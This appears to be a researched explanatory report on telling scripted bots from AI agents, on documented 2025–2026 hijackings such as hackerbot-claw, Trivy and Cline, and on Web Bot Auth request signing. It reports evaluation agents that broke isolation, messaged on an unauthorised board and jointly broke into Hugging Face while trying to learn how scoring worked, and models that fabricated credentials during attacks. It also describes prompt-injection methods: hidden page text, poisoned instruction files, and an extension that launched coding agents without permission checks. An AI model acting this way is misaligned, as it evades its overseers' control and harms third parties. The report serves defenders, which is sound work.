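# Telling autonomous AI agents from scripted bots, and the hijacking of bots by AI agents

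## What separates a scripted bot from an AI agent

A bot is a program that uses websites and other online services without a person controlling it. Search engines run bots to index pages, companies run them to check that their own sites work, and fraudsters run them to test stolen passwords. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites industry figures that put bots at between 30% and 50% of web traffic.

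A scripted bot follows rules that its developer wrote in advance. For most of the web's history, bots worked this way. Since about 2023, developers have also built AI agents, in which an AI model observes a page, chooses the next action and carries it out through software tools, repeating these steps until the task ends. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text in response to text and often images. The operator of a bot or agent is whoever runs it and is responsible for it.

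The difference matters to website owners, who may want to allow one and block the other. It also matters when investigating an attack, because a script's code explains what it did, while an agent's actions may also depend on something it read while running.

### Three classes of bot

The simplest bots are plain web clients such as cURL and Scrapy. They request a page over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use, and receive its raw source text. They contain no browser, so they cannot run JavaScript, which many sites use to display their content. They are very cheap to run, so large-scale collectors rely on them. Fayolle and colleagues place GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data, in this category.

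Browser automation frameworks (Selenium, Puppeteer, Playwright) let a program click, scroll and type in a real browser, which runs the page's JavaScript. This makes the traffic look much more like a person's. The program still follows a script, and it often gets stuck on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to separate people from programs, because the script's author cannot write down the answer beforehand.

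AI agents mostly use the same frameworks as scripted bots. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that at each step the model outputs a "tool call", which the surrounding software, the harness, turns into a command to Playwright or to Chrome's control interface. A script and an agent can therefore control identical browsers through identical libraries, and the only certain difference is where the next command comes from.

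### One booking form, handled twice

Suppose a bot has to book a one-way flight from Oslo. The form has a departure field, a date field and a search button, and the author of a script writes three lines for Playwright:

```
await page.getByLabel('From').fill('Oslo');
await page.getByLabel('Date').fill('2026-11-02');
await page.locator('button.btn-search-main').click();
```

Then a designer restyles the button and changes its label from "Search" to "Find flights". The form now also requires a choice between "Return" and "One way".

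The script fills in the two fields and fails at the third line, which looks for the button by its CSS class, a styling name that users never see. No element on the new page has that class. Playwright's *Best Practices* guide warns of this problem and recommends finding a button by its role and visible name. A script that looked for a button named "Search" would have worked with the new styling but failed because of the new label. If the author then corrects the label, the form still rejects the search because the script has no line for the return-or-one-way choice. A careful author can foresee some of these changes and write alternatives for them, but each alternative is one more rule fixed in advance.

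An agent starts from the task in words, such as "book a one-way flight from Oslo on 2 November". The harness sends the model this task and a description of the current page. The model replies with one instruction, such as typing "Oslo" into the field marked "From". The harness carries it out, then sends the model the original task with a new description of the page. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agent security, describes the same cycle. When the model reaches the new choice, it can pick "One way" because the task contains those words, and it can treat "Find flights" as the search button because the phrase means the same thing. If the form returns an error message, the next description includes it. The loop ends when the model marks the task complete or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

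AI agents differ in how they read a web page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that work from screenshots, agents that read the DOM (the browser's internal tree of page elements), and agents that read the accessibility tree, a shorter list of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers use. The choice affects behaviour that a site can observe. If the search button is below the visible part of the page, a screenshot-based agent may have to scroll before selecting it, while a DOM-based agent may select it at once.

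This flexibility slows agents down, because they have to wait for a model's response at every step. On the test site that Wang and colleagues built, all seven agents completed a flight-booking form with date pickers, drop-down menus and radio buttons. They typically took up to three minutes per task, though one, Skyvern, took up to ten.

Agents do not always cope with a changed page either. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that its testing agent recovered by itself from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script, though this figure comes from the tool's own developers. *StressWeb* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on deliberately altered pages, found that many agents repeated actions. On unaltered pages, 58.4% of runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, and in the two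 worst altered settings about 96% did. Such repetition makes an agent look a lot like a broken script from the outside. Some agents in the benchmark also stopped early and reported success.

### Mixed cases

A scripted bot takes actions its developer chose beforehand, whereas an AI agent uses a model to choose each next action during the run. Many systems do some of both.

A script that collects hotel reviews, sends them to a model once for a summary, and posts the summary to a fixed address is a scripted bot, because the model chooses none of the actions. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction. It reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and calls the rest "workflows", in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer wrote. One workflow pattern, routing, is a borderline case because the model does make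 a choice, but only one, and from a fixed list. For example, it might read a customer's message and select which of several ready-made procedures to run.

When a user asks ChatGPT about a web page, the service may fetch it with a plain web client called ChatGPT-User. A conversation with a model triggers the visit, but the website receives a bare HTTP request like those cURL sends.

A model can also write the script. Playwright now comes with three model-driven helpers: a planner that explores a site and drafts a test plan, a generator that turns the plan into code, and a healer that repairs the code when it fails. The finished code runs without a model. After a failure, the healer replays the failing steps, looks for equivalent elements on the changed page, patches the code and runs it again until it passes or a limit stops the loop. On the booking site, such a system could look scripted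 for months, act as an agent for a few minutes after the redesign, and then look scripted again. In *WALT* (2025), an agent explores a site beforehand and builds reusable tools, and a single tool may combine fixed clicks with steps left to an agent.

Both agents and scripted bots can also involve people. Agents can pause at checkpoints for a person's judgement, and some, such as Claude for Chrome, run inside the user's own browser. The user may log in, let the agent search, correct it, and press the payment button themselves, all in one session from one home IP address. Some attackers who use scripted bots pay human workers at "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the puzzles their scripts would fail.

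The question "script or agent?" is therefore best asked about a stretch of activity, because it may have no single answer for a whole program or even a whole visit.

### Four questions

People who ask whether a visitor is "a bot" usually run together four questions:

- Is this a person or software?
- If it is software, is it scripted or model-driven?
- Who operates it?
- Is the operator still in control of it?

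Whether a visitor to a website is software, what chooses its actions, who runs it and who currently controls it are separate questions. For example, a travel agency in Oslo might run software that uses a model to choose its clicks on a booking site, and a stranger might then take over that software to collect passport numbers. Hijacking means taking control of a bot, its credentials or its instructions without the operator's consent.

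Each kind of evidence helps with only part of this. A CAPTCHA tests only for a person, and Fayolle and colleagues note that machine learning now solves many of the older types. A fingerprint, a set of observed traits of the network connection, browser or behaviour, can help show that software is at work and what kind it is. A cryptographic signature on a request, as in the proposed internet standard Web Bot Auth, can indicate who the operator is, but scripts and agents can both sign requests. After a hijacking, the signature, browser and typing rhythm may all remain unchanged.

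Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for more than a fifth of all websites, argues in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that the first two questions get too much attention, because there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". It sees no important difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them. It says a site should ask instead whether the traffic is an attack, or whether a crawler's load is proportionate to the visitors it sends back. This is persuasive as advice on whom to let in, but less so for other purposes. Wang and colleagues point to traffic statistics and to schemes that charge AI crawlers per page, both of which require someone to establish what the visitor is. Cloudflare also grants that detecting automation "remains critical". An investigator has even more reason to ask what the visitor is, since server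 logs don't directly record intent.

### Early proposals

Proposals for marking or recognising software are older than today's agents. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2008), in *Behavioral biometrics for verification and recognition of malicious software agents*, applied their statistical methods for recognising people by their behaviour to programs, and reported that the approach was feasible. *Artimetrics* (Yampolskiy and Gavrilova, 2012) presented a field of that name, intended to identify, classify and authenticate robots, software and virtual-world characters without a central authority. Behavioural fingerprinting of AI agents is recognisably the same project. *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* (2026) takes up the biometric side and explores ways to give agents and robots lasting identities, such as faces, that match no real person on record.

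In *On the Origin of Samples* (2016), which is mostly about telling engineered organisms from natural ones, Yampolskiy also argued that there is no general way to attribute an output to a particular algorithm if the candidates have unlimited computing resources and are equally likely at the outset. Very different processes can produce the same result. Makers who want recognition can add a digital signature or a watermark (a hidden pattern that a detector can test for), but others can try to erase the evidence to stay hidden.

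In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law to stop people from mistaking autonomous systems for something else. The title refers to a British act of 1865 that made a person with a red flag walk ahead of every motor vehicle. Under Walsh's proposal, designers would make such mistakes unlikely, and each system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". The other agent could also be software, so a bot negotiating the price of a car should learn whether it is dealing with a person or the dealer's bot. Walsh thought some exceptions were worth debating, such as interactive fiction and companions for the elderly, and he left lawyers to define "autonomous system". California has since passed a similar law, which a 2019 law firm note cited in *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes as a ban on undeclared bots. Such laws only work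 when operators obey them. Most online poker sites, one of Walsh's examples, already banned bots, but players still had reason to wonder about their opponents.

### How to count a detector's mistakes

When operators do not declare their software, a site has to guess what it is, and studies use a few standard measures to assess these guesses. Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits, 100 of them from AI agents. A detector flags 180 visits, and 90 of those come from agents.

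Recall is the share of the agents that the detector caught: 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its alarms that were right: 90 of 180, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of the other visitors that it flagged wrongly: 90 of 9,900, or about 0.9%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here gives 0.64. F1 falls sharply if either component is low, so a detector cannot earn a good score by flagging everyone.

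Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 99% in this example. A detector that never flagged anybody would also score 99%.

Precision depends on the mix of visitors as much as on the detector. If the same detector classifies 100 agents and 100 other visitors, a mix closer to that of many experiments, its precision rises from 50% to about 99%, while its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. A high precision or F1 score from a balanced test site therefore does not carry over to a site where agents are rare.

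### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from an input of any length. The same input always gives the same hash. With a secure formula such as SHA-256, changing one character of the input gives an unrelated hash, and there is no known practical way to recover the input from the hash. Fingerprinting tools use hashes as compact labels. JA4, for instance, condenses the technical details that a client sends when it opens an encrypted connection. Chrome shuffles some of those details at random, which would change the hash every time, so JA4 sorts them first. Because the computation uses no secret, two strangers with the same software can produce the same JA4 value, so the value can suggest a kind of software but cannot prove who runs it.

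To sign its requests, an operator first generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. For each request, the operator's software computes a value, called a digital signature, from the request and the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone has altered the signed text or signed it with a different key.

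Public-key encryption hides a message's content but does not identify its sender. The sender scrambles the message with the recipient's public key, which anyone can look up and use, and only the holder of the private key can read it. Similarly, the padlock in a browser's address bar means that outsiders cannot read the traffic and that the website has proved its identity, but visitors normally have not proved who they are.

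A valid signature shows that the signer had access to the private key, but the signer could be a thief who copied it.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can also redirect an AI agent without stealing any key, through prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. This weakness comes from the agent's loop, which gives the model both the operator's task and the page's content as input, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell commands from content. On the booking site, the attacker might add an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to enter the traveller's passport number in the comment field. A person would not notice it, but an agent that reads the DOM may well receive it, since the DOM can include text that the screen does not show. If the model complies, the harness will type in the number and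 sign the request with the operator's genuine key.

The three-line Playwright script would ignore the same sentence, because it has no rule that turns page text into commands. To hijack a scripted bot, an attacker needs access to its code, its credentials or the machine it runs on.

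## Case reports of bots hijacked by AI agents

Two of the best-documented hijackings of 2026 took place on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project keeps its files in a repository. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, or report a problem by opening an issue. Many projects use workflows, small programs that GitHub runs automatically after such events, for example to test proposed code. Most workflows are scripted bots. They often hold access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and some tokens let the holder change the project's code or publish new versions.

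### Routes into a bot

The simplest way to hijack a bot is to steal its token. GitHub then attributes the thief's actions to the bot, just as a website would still accept signed requests from a hijacked agent.

Attackers can also exploit a workflow that runs a stranger's input with the project's own permissions. For example, if a workflow checks the quality of each pull request by running the submitted code, and that code can access a powerful token, a stranger can submit code that copies the token. A less obvious flaw is inserting the name of a submitted file into a command, because a file name can itself contain a command.

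If the bot uses a model, an attacker can try prompt injection. Some projects have a model read each new issue and assign it to a team, so instructions hidden in an issue reach the model. The harm depends on the tools the model can use. A model that can only add labels is a poor target, but one that can run any command gives a successful attacker about as much control as a flawed workflow would.

The attacker may be a person, a script or an AI agent, and the reports are often unclear about who hijacked whom. People take over AI agents more often than AI agents take over somebody else's bots. In a policy report on detecting AI-run cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) mention an early case from September 2025, known as s1ngularity, in which attackers hijacked their targets' AI agents and used them to manage the theft of data.

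### The hackerbot-claw campaign

On 20 February 2026, someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. A week later the account began attacking the workflows of well-known projects. Sharma (2026) published the first detailed report, *hackerbot-claw*, for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for workflows. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the campaign from the perspective of one target, the software company Datadog, in *When an AI agent came knocking*. They counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories.

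Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, analysed the campaign for another security company, Pillar Security, and disagrees with Sharma about one of the seven main targets.

| Project | What the workflow did with the stranger's input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Ran submitted code during a quality check | Code ran, and the attacker obtained a token with write access |
| akri | Ran a submitted version script | Code ran |
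| datadog-iac-scanner | Treated a file name as a command | Code ran, and the attacker added a harmless change on a new branch |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Treated a branch name as a command | Sharma thinks the code probably ran; Cohen calls it unconfirmed |
| RustPython | Treated a branch name as a command | The command started but failed on an encoding error |
| Trivy | Ran a submitted setup step | The attacker used a stolen token to empty the repository |
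| ambient-code | Gave a submitted instruction file to an AI code reviewer | The model did not follow the instructions |

Sharma's post, which he updated during the campaign, gives the number of successful attacks as four, five and six in different places. The count is uncertain partly because investigators often had to infer from timing whether the attacker's code had run. In the Microsoft case, a step that should take milliseconds lasted 2 minutes and 38 seconds, which is consistent with a workflow downloading and running something else. The evidence from awesome-go is better because the build logs show that the submitted program ran. That attack took six attempts over 18 hours. Cohen could not establish whether anyone used the stolen token before it expired about an hour later.

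Datadog's account is firmer because it had its own logs. The attacker opened a pull request at 05:26 UTC on 27 February, and within 17 seconds the workflow had run the hidden command, which failed. Datadog's model-based review system flagged the pull request about half a minute after it appeared. A second attempt eighteen minutes later worked, and the attacker used the workflow's permissions to add a branch named with a robot and a lobster emoji. Hamsen and colleagues found that company-wide rules had stopped the attacker from changing the main code, and that the workflow exposed no critical secrets.

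These workflows are the clearest examples of scripted bots doing an outsider's work during the campaign. In most of them, the attacker controlled the bot for only a few minutes.

### Trivy and the theft of aqua-bot's token

Trivy is a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. Its maker, Aqua Security, used a service account called aqua-bot for automated work across its GitHub projects. According to BoostSecurity, a security company, at least 33 workflows used the account's token, which gave access to repositories across the organisation. An attacker stole the token and could then act as aqua-bot.

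Early accounts describe a single rapid attack. Sharma and Cohen both wrote that hackerbot-claw stole the token through its own pull request on 28 February, and Cohen put all the damage within 45 minutes. The maintainers' audit logs, which Robert, in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, relays, give a slower sequence:

- 27 February, 00:18 UTC: a different account opens a malicious pull request and closes it at once.
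- 27 February, 12:01: someone begins using the stolen token.
- 28 February, 03:17: hackerbot-claw opens its own pull request.
- 1 March, 00:14: an automated script deletes years of Trivy releases. Thirteen minutes later, the attacker renames the repository and puts an empty one in its place.

So the thief was already using the token 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* traces the earlier account, MegaGame10418, to a similar attack a month before on a test repository belonging to the company New Relic. The investigators recovered the account's code, which used a publicly known method of reading secrets from a running workflow's memory. They think the account most likely received the token at about 00:27 on 27 February, nine minutes after its own pull request.

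A Trivy maintainer thinks both accounts probably belonged to the same attacker, because the country code, client software and token hash matched. Even if that is true, the logs don't fully support the headline that an AI bot wiped Trivy. The theft probably came from an account that was never presented as an AI, and a script carried out the deletion. A model may have written the code for either step, but nothing in the logs establishes that.

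Hackerbot-claw also left a message in the repository claiming to have revoked the token as a favour to the maintainers. If the audit logs are accurate, someone used a stolen token to delete the releases almost a day later, so either the claim was false or the attacker held another token. This is also a reason to doubt the account's description of itself in its profile.

Aqua Security reported that an attacker again tried to use aqua-bot, this time to add malicious workflows to three of the company's other projects, and that the Trivy team contained the attack on 19 March. The company's account does not establish what kind of attacker was using the bot.

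### Attempts on bots that use a model

During the same campaign, hackerbot-claw tried to hijack AI agents. The ambient-code project used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to review each pull request after reading a file of project instructions. The attacker submitted a new version of that file with instructions to deface the project's front page and post a false approval. Claude did not follow them and instead posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again, rewording the demands more calmly to look like ordinary project policy, and Claude rejected those as well.

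Sharma says the model's detection was the only defence that held in the campaign. But he also describes a second barrier, a workflow that let the reviewer read and comment on pull requests but not change files. Even a successful injection could not have defaced the page, although it might have produced the false approval.

A few hours after the attack on Datadog's scanner, the attacker opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where a Claude-based bot sorts incoming reports. In one, the attacker told the bot to label every open issue "HackerBot Claw Reviewed". In the other, the attacker tried to get added to the list of people responsible for the code, under a user name that did not exist. Claude's output showed that it recognised both as injections and continued sorting.

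These results are encouraging but come from a handful of attempts. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own test figures, in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the small model Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% after ten attempts. They also counted more than 10,000 public workflows that used Anthropic's GitHub tool, so an agent that could attack each one many times would not need a high success rate to hijack some of them.

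The attack on Trivy also led to an attempt to hijack AI agents using ordinary code. The attacker used access from the stolen token to publish an altered Trivy extension for a code editor. When a developer opened a project, the extension looked for five AI coding agents, started any it found with their permission checks turned off, and told them to collect passwords and keys. One version presented this as a legal investigation. A later version told the agents to store what they found in a new repository under the developer's own account. Cohen found no public repositories with the expected name, so it is unclear whether the method ever worked.

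### Agent, script or person?

The word "autonomous" came from hackerbot-claw's own profile and spread quickly. Sharma and Robinson (2026) both used it on 1 March, Robinson in a security advisory titled *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*. Cohen then checked the claim against the traces the account had left on GitHub.

Some of those traces clearly came from software. The account copied one project and uploaded a change to the copy 11 seconds later. Its probes ran in cycles of 59 seconds, and its pull requests carried structured session numbers. At awesome-go, a version that stole the token followed 11 minutes after the first code ran.

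Other traces suggested that a person was involved. A workflow updated the account's profile with the latest results, and someone had started 10 of the workflow's 69 runs by hand. Those runs fell into two daily time windows that would suit an operator in the Americas, though Cohen gave that little weight. Shortly after the token theft at Trivy, the account cut its profile updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, which made it less conspicuous. Cohen called the "autonomous agent" persona "partly functional, partly cover story". He concluded that a person chose the targets and methods, while a language model wrote the attack code and carried out the attempts.

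I would trust this conclusion more than the evidence for some of its parts.

The 11-second gap rules out a person typing, but Cohen acknowledges that an ordinary script could have uploaded a change prepared earlier. He treats the choice of famous projects as a sign of human judgement, though a model could have sorted projects by popularity. He reads the two issues at Datadog as decoys for reconnaissance, but Datadog found that they contained prompt injections aimed at its sorting bot. Both injections failed.

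The text of those issues is better evidence against a fixed script. It cited particular rules from Datadog's instructions to its sorting bot and told the bot to ignore them, so the writer, human or AI, had read those instructions. A model could have done this alone, or a person could have done it with a chatbot. How much of the work each did can only be estimated, because GitHub's records contain the attacker's actions but not the conversation with the model.

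### The takeover of Cline's issue-sorting bot

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to new issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, explains that any GitHub user could trigger this bot and that the model could run commands on the machine hosting it.

The bot had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (a store of saved files) with the workflow that published a new test version every night. That workflow held the tokens for releasing Cline to the public. Someone who controlled the bot could plant files in the cache and wait for the workflow to load them.

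In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw and reporting it on 1 January 2026. In his tests on a copy of the repository, Claude followed the injected instructions every time. After several unanswered messages, he published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline's developers then began replacing the tokens, but they deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which programmers install software, so the exposed token still worked.

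On 17 February someone used it to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. Cline published a corrected version eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of machines may be lower than the headline states, because one machine can download a package more than once.

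Rizwan identifies the attacker only as a third party. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained a prompt injection. The account that opened it was called "glthub-actions", with a lower-case L in place of the "i" in "github". The wording matched tests that Khan had left visible in a public repository, where an attacker could have copied the method before Khan published it.

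Bargury judged the account's owner to be a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. The account had probed New Relic's test repository the day before, and the altered Cline package carried no malware. His reading is reasonable, but it depends on the inference that the same person opened the January issue and published the February package. Khan makes the same connection, but qualifies it with "presumably". He had received an anonymous email on 10 February from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials.

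The "agents" in Bargury's title are Cline, OpenClaw and the issue-sorting bot, none of which was the attacker. On the available evidence, a person hijacked an AI agent in the Cline case, so it should not count as an AI agent hijacking a bot.

### People directing an AI agent: GTG-1002

The investigators of hackerbot-claw had to work out from outside whether a model was involved. Anthropic had a better view of an espionage campaign it detected in September 2025, because the attackers were using its product. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government bodies.

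According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a human operator gave tasks to groups of Claude Code instances, which then carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, including looking for weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. Klein, discussing Anthropic's findings with CyberScoop, stressed how much work people had done beforehand to build the software framework that coordinated the agents. He described building it as the hardest part of the operation.

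The 80–90% figure therefore covers tactical operations but leaves out much of the planning and preparation. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, which it called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos argued that the attackers had used existing tools and replaced the usual human operator with an agent. He saw less time to respond as the only new problem for defenders.

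The GTG-1002 attackers ran their own instances of Claude Code. They misused the product and manipulated the model, but they did not take over another operator's running agent. TechRadar's headline used the word "hijacked", but the campaign was not a hijacking in the sense that applies to aqua-bot or Cline. It resembles Cohen's description of hackerbot-claw, in which people set the direction and a model did most of the work. Anthropic could support this account with records from its own service, though outsiders cannot verify its percentage.

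### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though their operator had not intended the attack. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had likely carried it out, and it announced this the next day.

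OpenAI identified the source four days after the victim disclosed the attack and a week after the attack ended. It could do so because the agents had been running in its own evaluation of their hacking abilities. If a less forthcoming operator had run them, identifying the source could have taken much longer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. The report describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

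This was a case of agents acting together, not of an AI agent hijacking other bots. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had lost effective control of them even though no outsider had taken them over. According to TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots*, the break-in combined stolen credentials with a previously unknown software flaw. If any of those credentials belonged to an automated account, taking over that account would count as hijacking, but as one step in a larger attack.

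Anthropic, like OpenAI, found that its models had attacked real systems. On 30 July it disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into three organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the incidents went back to April, so up to three months may have passed before the public learned that an AI model was responsible.

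### Attacks that went unrecorded

Attacks are reported only if someone notices them, and the attackers described here were unusually easy to notice. Hackerbot-claw advertised itself as an AI agent, signed its work with emoji and published a running list of its results. The developers behind the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents had records of their own models and chose to disclose what they found. A criminal who took care to hide an agent's activity would leave neither kind of evidence.

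An AI agent's techniques might not identify it either. Sophos wrote of the Anthropic incidents that the methods are the same whether an AI agent or a person is on the other end of the connection. The models got in through weak passwords, reused credentials and pages left open by mistake, which scripts have exploited for years. A victim could log such an intrusion as an ordinary automated scan, and nothing in the log would show the mistake.

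Model providers can see more, but an attacker can split the work between them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a compromise of Mexican government and water utilities in which the attackers used OpenAI's models alongside Claude. Each company would have seen only part of that operation, and neither would see what a model running on the attacker's own computers was doing.

An attack may also be wrongly attributed to an AI agent. An attacker may claim to be one for attention or as cover, and a security company has reason to prefer the more striking story. If the same attacker was behind MegaGame10418 and hackerbot-claw, that attacker appeared first as an unremarkable throwaway account and a few hours later as an autonomous AI.

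Nobody can therefore calculate a rate from these cases. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers lack the empirical evidence to assess the threat, and that almost nothing is known about how such agents behave. Honeypots, which are bait systems that record whoever attacks them, can at least provide the total number of visitors as a denominator. Nobody knows how many attacking AI agents are recorded as scripts in ordinary server logs.

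## What a signed request proves about a bot

Server logs don't reliably show who sent a request, because visitors supply much of the information in them. A request normally includes a User-Agent header, in which the software names itself, but any program can write any name there. Cloudflare pointed out in a May 2025 proposal that AI agents often give the name of the Chrome browser they control.

Websites can also compare a visitor's IP address with the ranges that bot operators publish. But unrelated customers of one cloud provider may share addresses, and the ranges change. An operator could instead share a secret password with each site, but this is impractical for a bot that visits millions of sites.

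Web Bot Auth instead uses digital signatures to identify bots whose operators want sites to recognise them. It builds on RFC 9421, a general standard for signing web requests, and adds rules about what a bot must sign and where a site finds the public key. The current text is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), whose two editors work at Cloudflare and Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the text on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's document history. It is still a draft.

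### One request, header by header

Suppose a company runs a shopping agent from the domain agent.example, and the agent is about to request a kettle's product page from shop.example. The company publishes its public key in a directory, a short file at a fixed address on its own domain. The key's entry includes an ID, which is a hash of the key, and can include the dates between which the key is valid.

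At noon UTC on 5 October 2026, the agent sends this request (with the key ID and signature shortened here):

```
GET /kettles/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1791201600;expires=1791201900
    ;keyid="u7Kd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zk3v...:
```

The first two lines would appear in any request. They ask shop.example for one page. The other headers do the following:

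- `Signature-Agent` tells the shop which domain publishes the public key.
- `Signature-Input` lists what the agent signed. Here that is the shop's domain name, which the standard calls `@authority`, and the `Signature-Agent` line. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and they give the signature a life of five minutes. The key ID picks out one key from the directory, and the tag marks the signature as made for Web Bot Auth.
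- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

To make the signature, the agent's software writes the signed parts out as a short text:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": (the whole Signature-Input value, after "sig1=")
```

The agent computes the signature from this text and the private key. It does not send the text, so the shop rebuilds it from the request it received, then uses the public key to check the signature against the rebuilt text.

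On the agent's first visit, the shop has no key for agent.example, so it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and keeps a copy for later visits. It must store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key at fraud.example, visit once so that the shop stores it, and then send requests that name agent.example but carry the fraudster's signature. A shop that looked up the key by its ID alone would find the fraudster's key, accept the signature and record the visit under agent.example. The company at agent.example could not detect this, because the shop would never contact its directory.

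Fetching the directory is also risky because a stranger chose the address that the shop's server contacts. The address could point to a machine inside the shop's private network, or to a file large enough to overload the server. Meunier and Major recommend blocking private addresses and limiting file size.

### Copying and replaying the request

Encryption hides the headers from most outsiders, but a relay server or a leaked log could expose them. The signature in the example covers only what the draft requires. An agent can also sign the method (`GET` to fetch a page, `POST` to submit a form) and the page's full address.

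| What someone does with a copied signature | Minimum signature | Method and full address also signed |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it to a different site | Fails | Fails |
| Sends it after the expiry time | Fails | Fails |
| Changes the expiry time | Fails | Fails |
| Requests another page on the same site | Passes | Fails |
| Submits a form instead of fetching a page | Passes | Fails |
| Changes the contents of a signed form | Passes | Passes |
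| Repeats the same request before it expires | Passes | Passes |

A copied request fails at another site because that site rebuilds the text with its own name in the first line. It also fails if sent after its expiry time, and changing that time alters the text the agent signed.

However, someone who copied the kettle request could use its signature to submit an order at the same shop within the five minutes. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, but someone who copied a minimum signature could then have up to a day to send the shop any request.

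To protect a form's contents, the agent must add and sign a hash of them. The draft makes this optional because most bots only fetch pages and hashing would delay large uploads. Hashing matters more for a shopping agent, since the form may contain the quantity and the delivery address.

A shop can block an identical repeat of a signed request only if the signature includes a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once. The shop also has to keep a record, shared across all its servers, of the nonces it has seen. A shop that wants more than the minimum can refuse a request and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce or covers particular parts of the request.

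### What a valid signature establishes

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone with a private key matching a public key published at agent.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that this does not establish who operates the bot, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The shop has verified a web address, so it can infer the operator if the address belongs to a well-known company, but it learns very little from an unfamiliar domain. An operator with a bad reputation can register another domain and start again.

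The signature also does not show that an AI model chose the action. In the draft, "agent" means any software that builds the request, and one of its two examples is cURL, a plain web client. A scripted crawler, an AI agent and a person clicking inside a rented remote browser could all send requests with valid signatures.

*Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a separate IETF draft, describes a file in which an operator gives its bot's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A bot can also declare its intentions in a signed header. The signature prevents others from altering the declaration, but the operator may still have lied in it.

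The shop cannot tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a person, a script or an agent. If the shop cannot reach the directory, it should treat a signed request as unverified rather than assume the signature is false.

### Verified bots and signed agents

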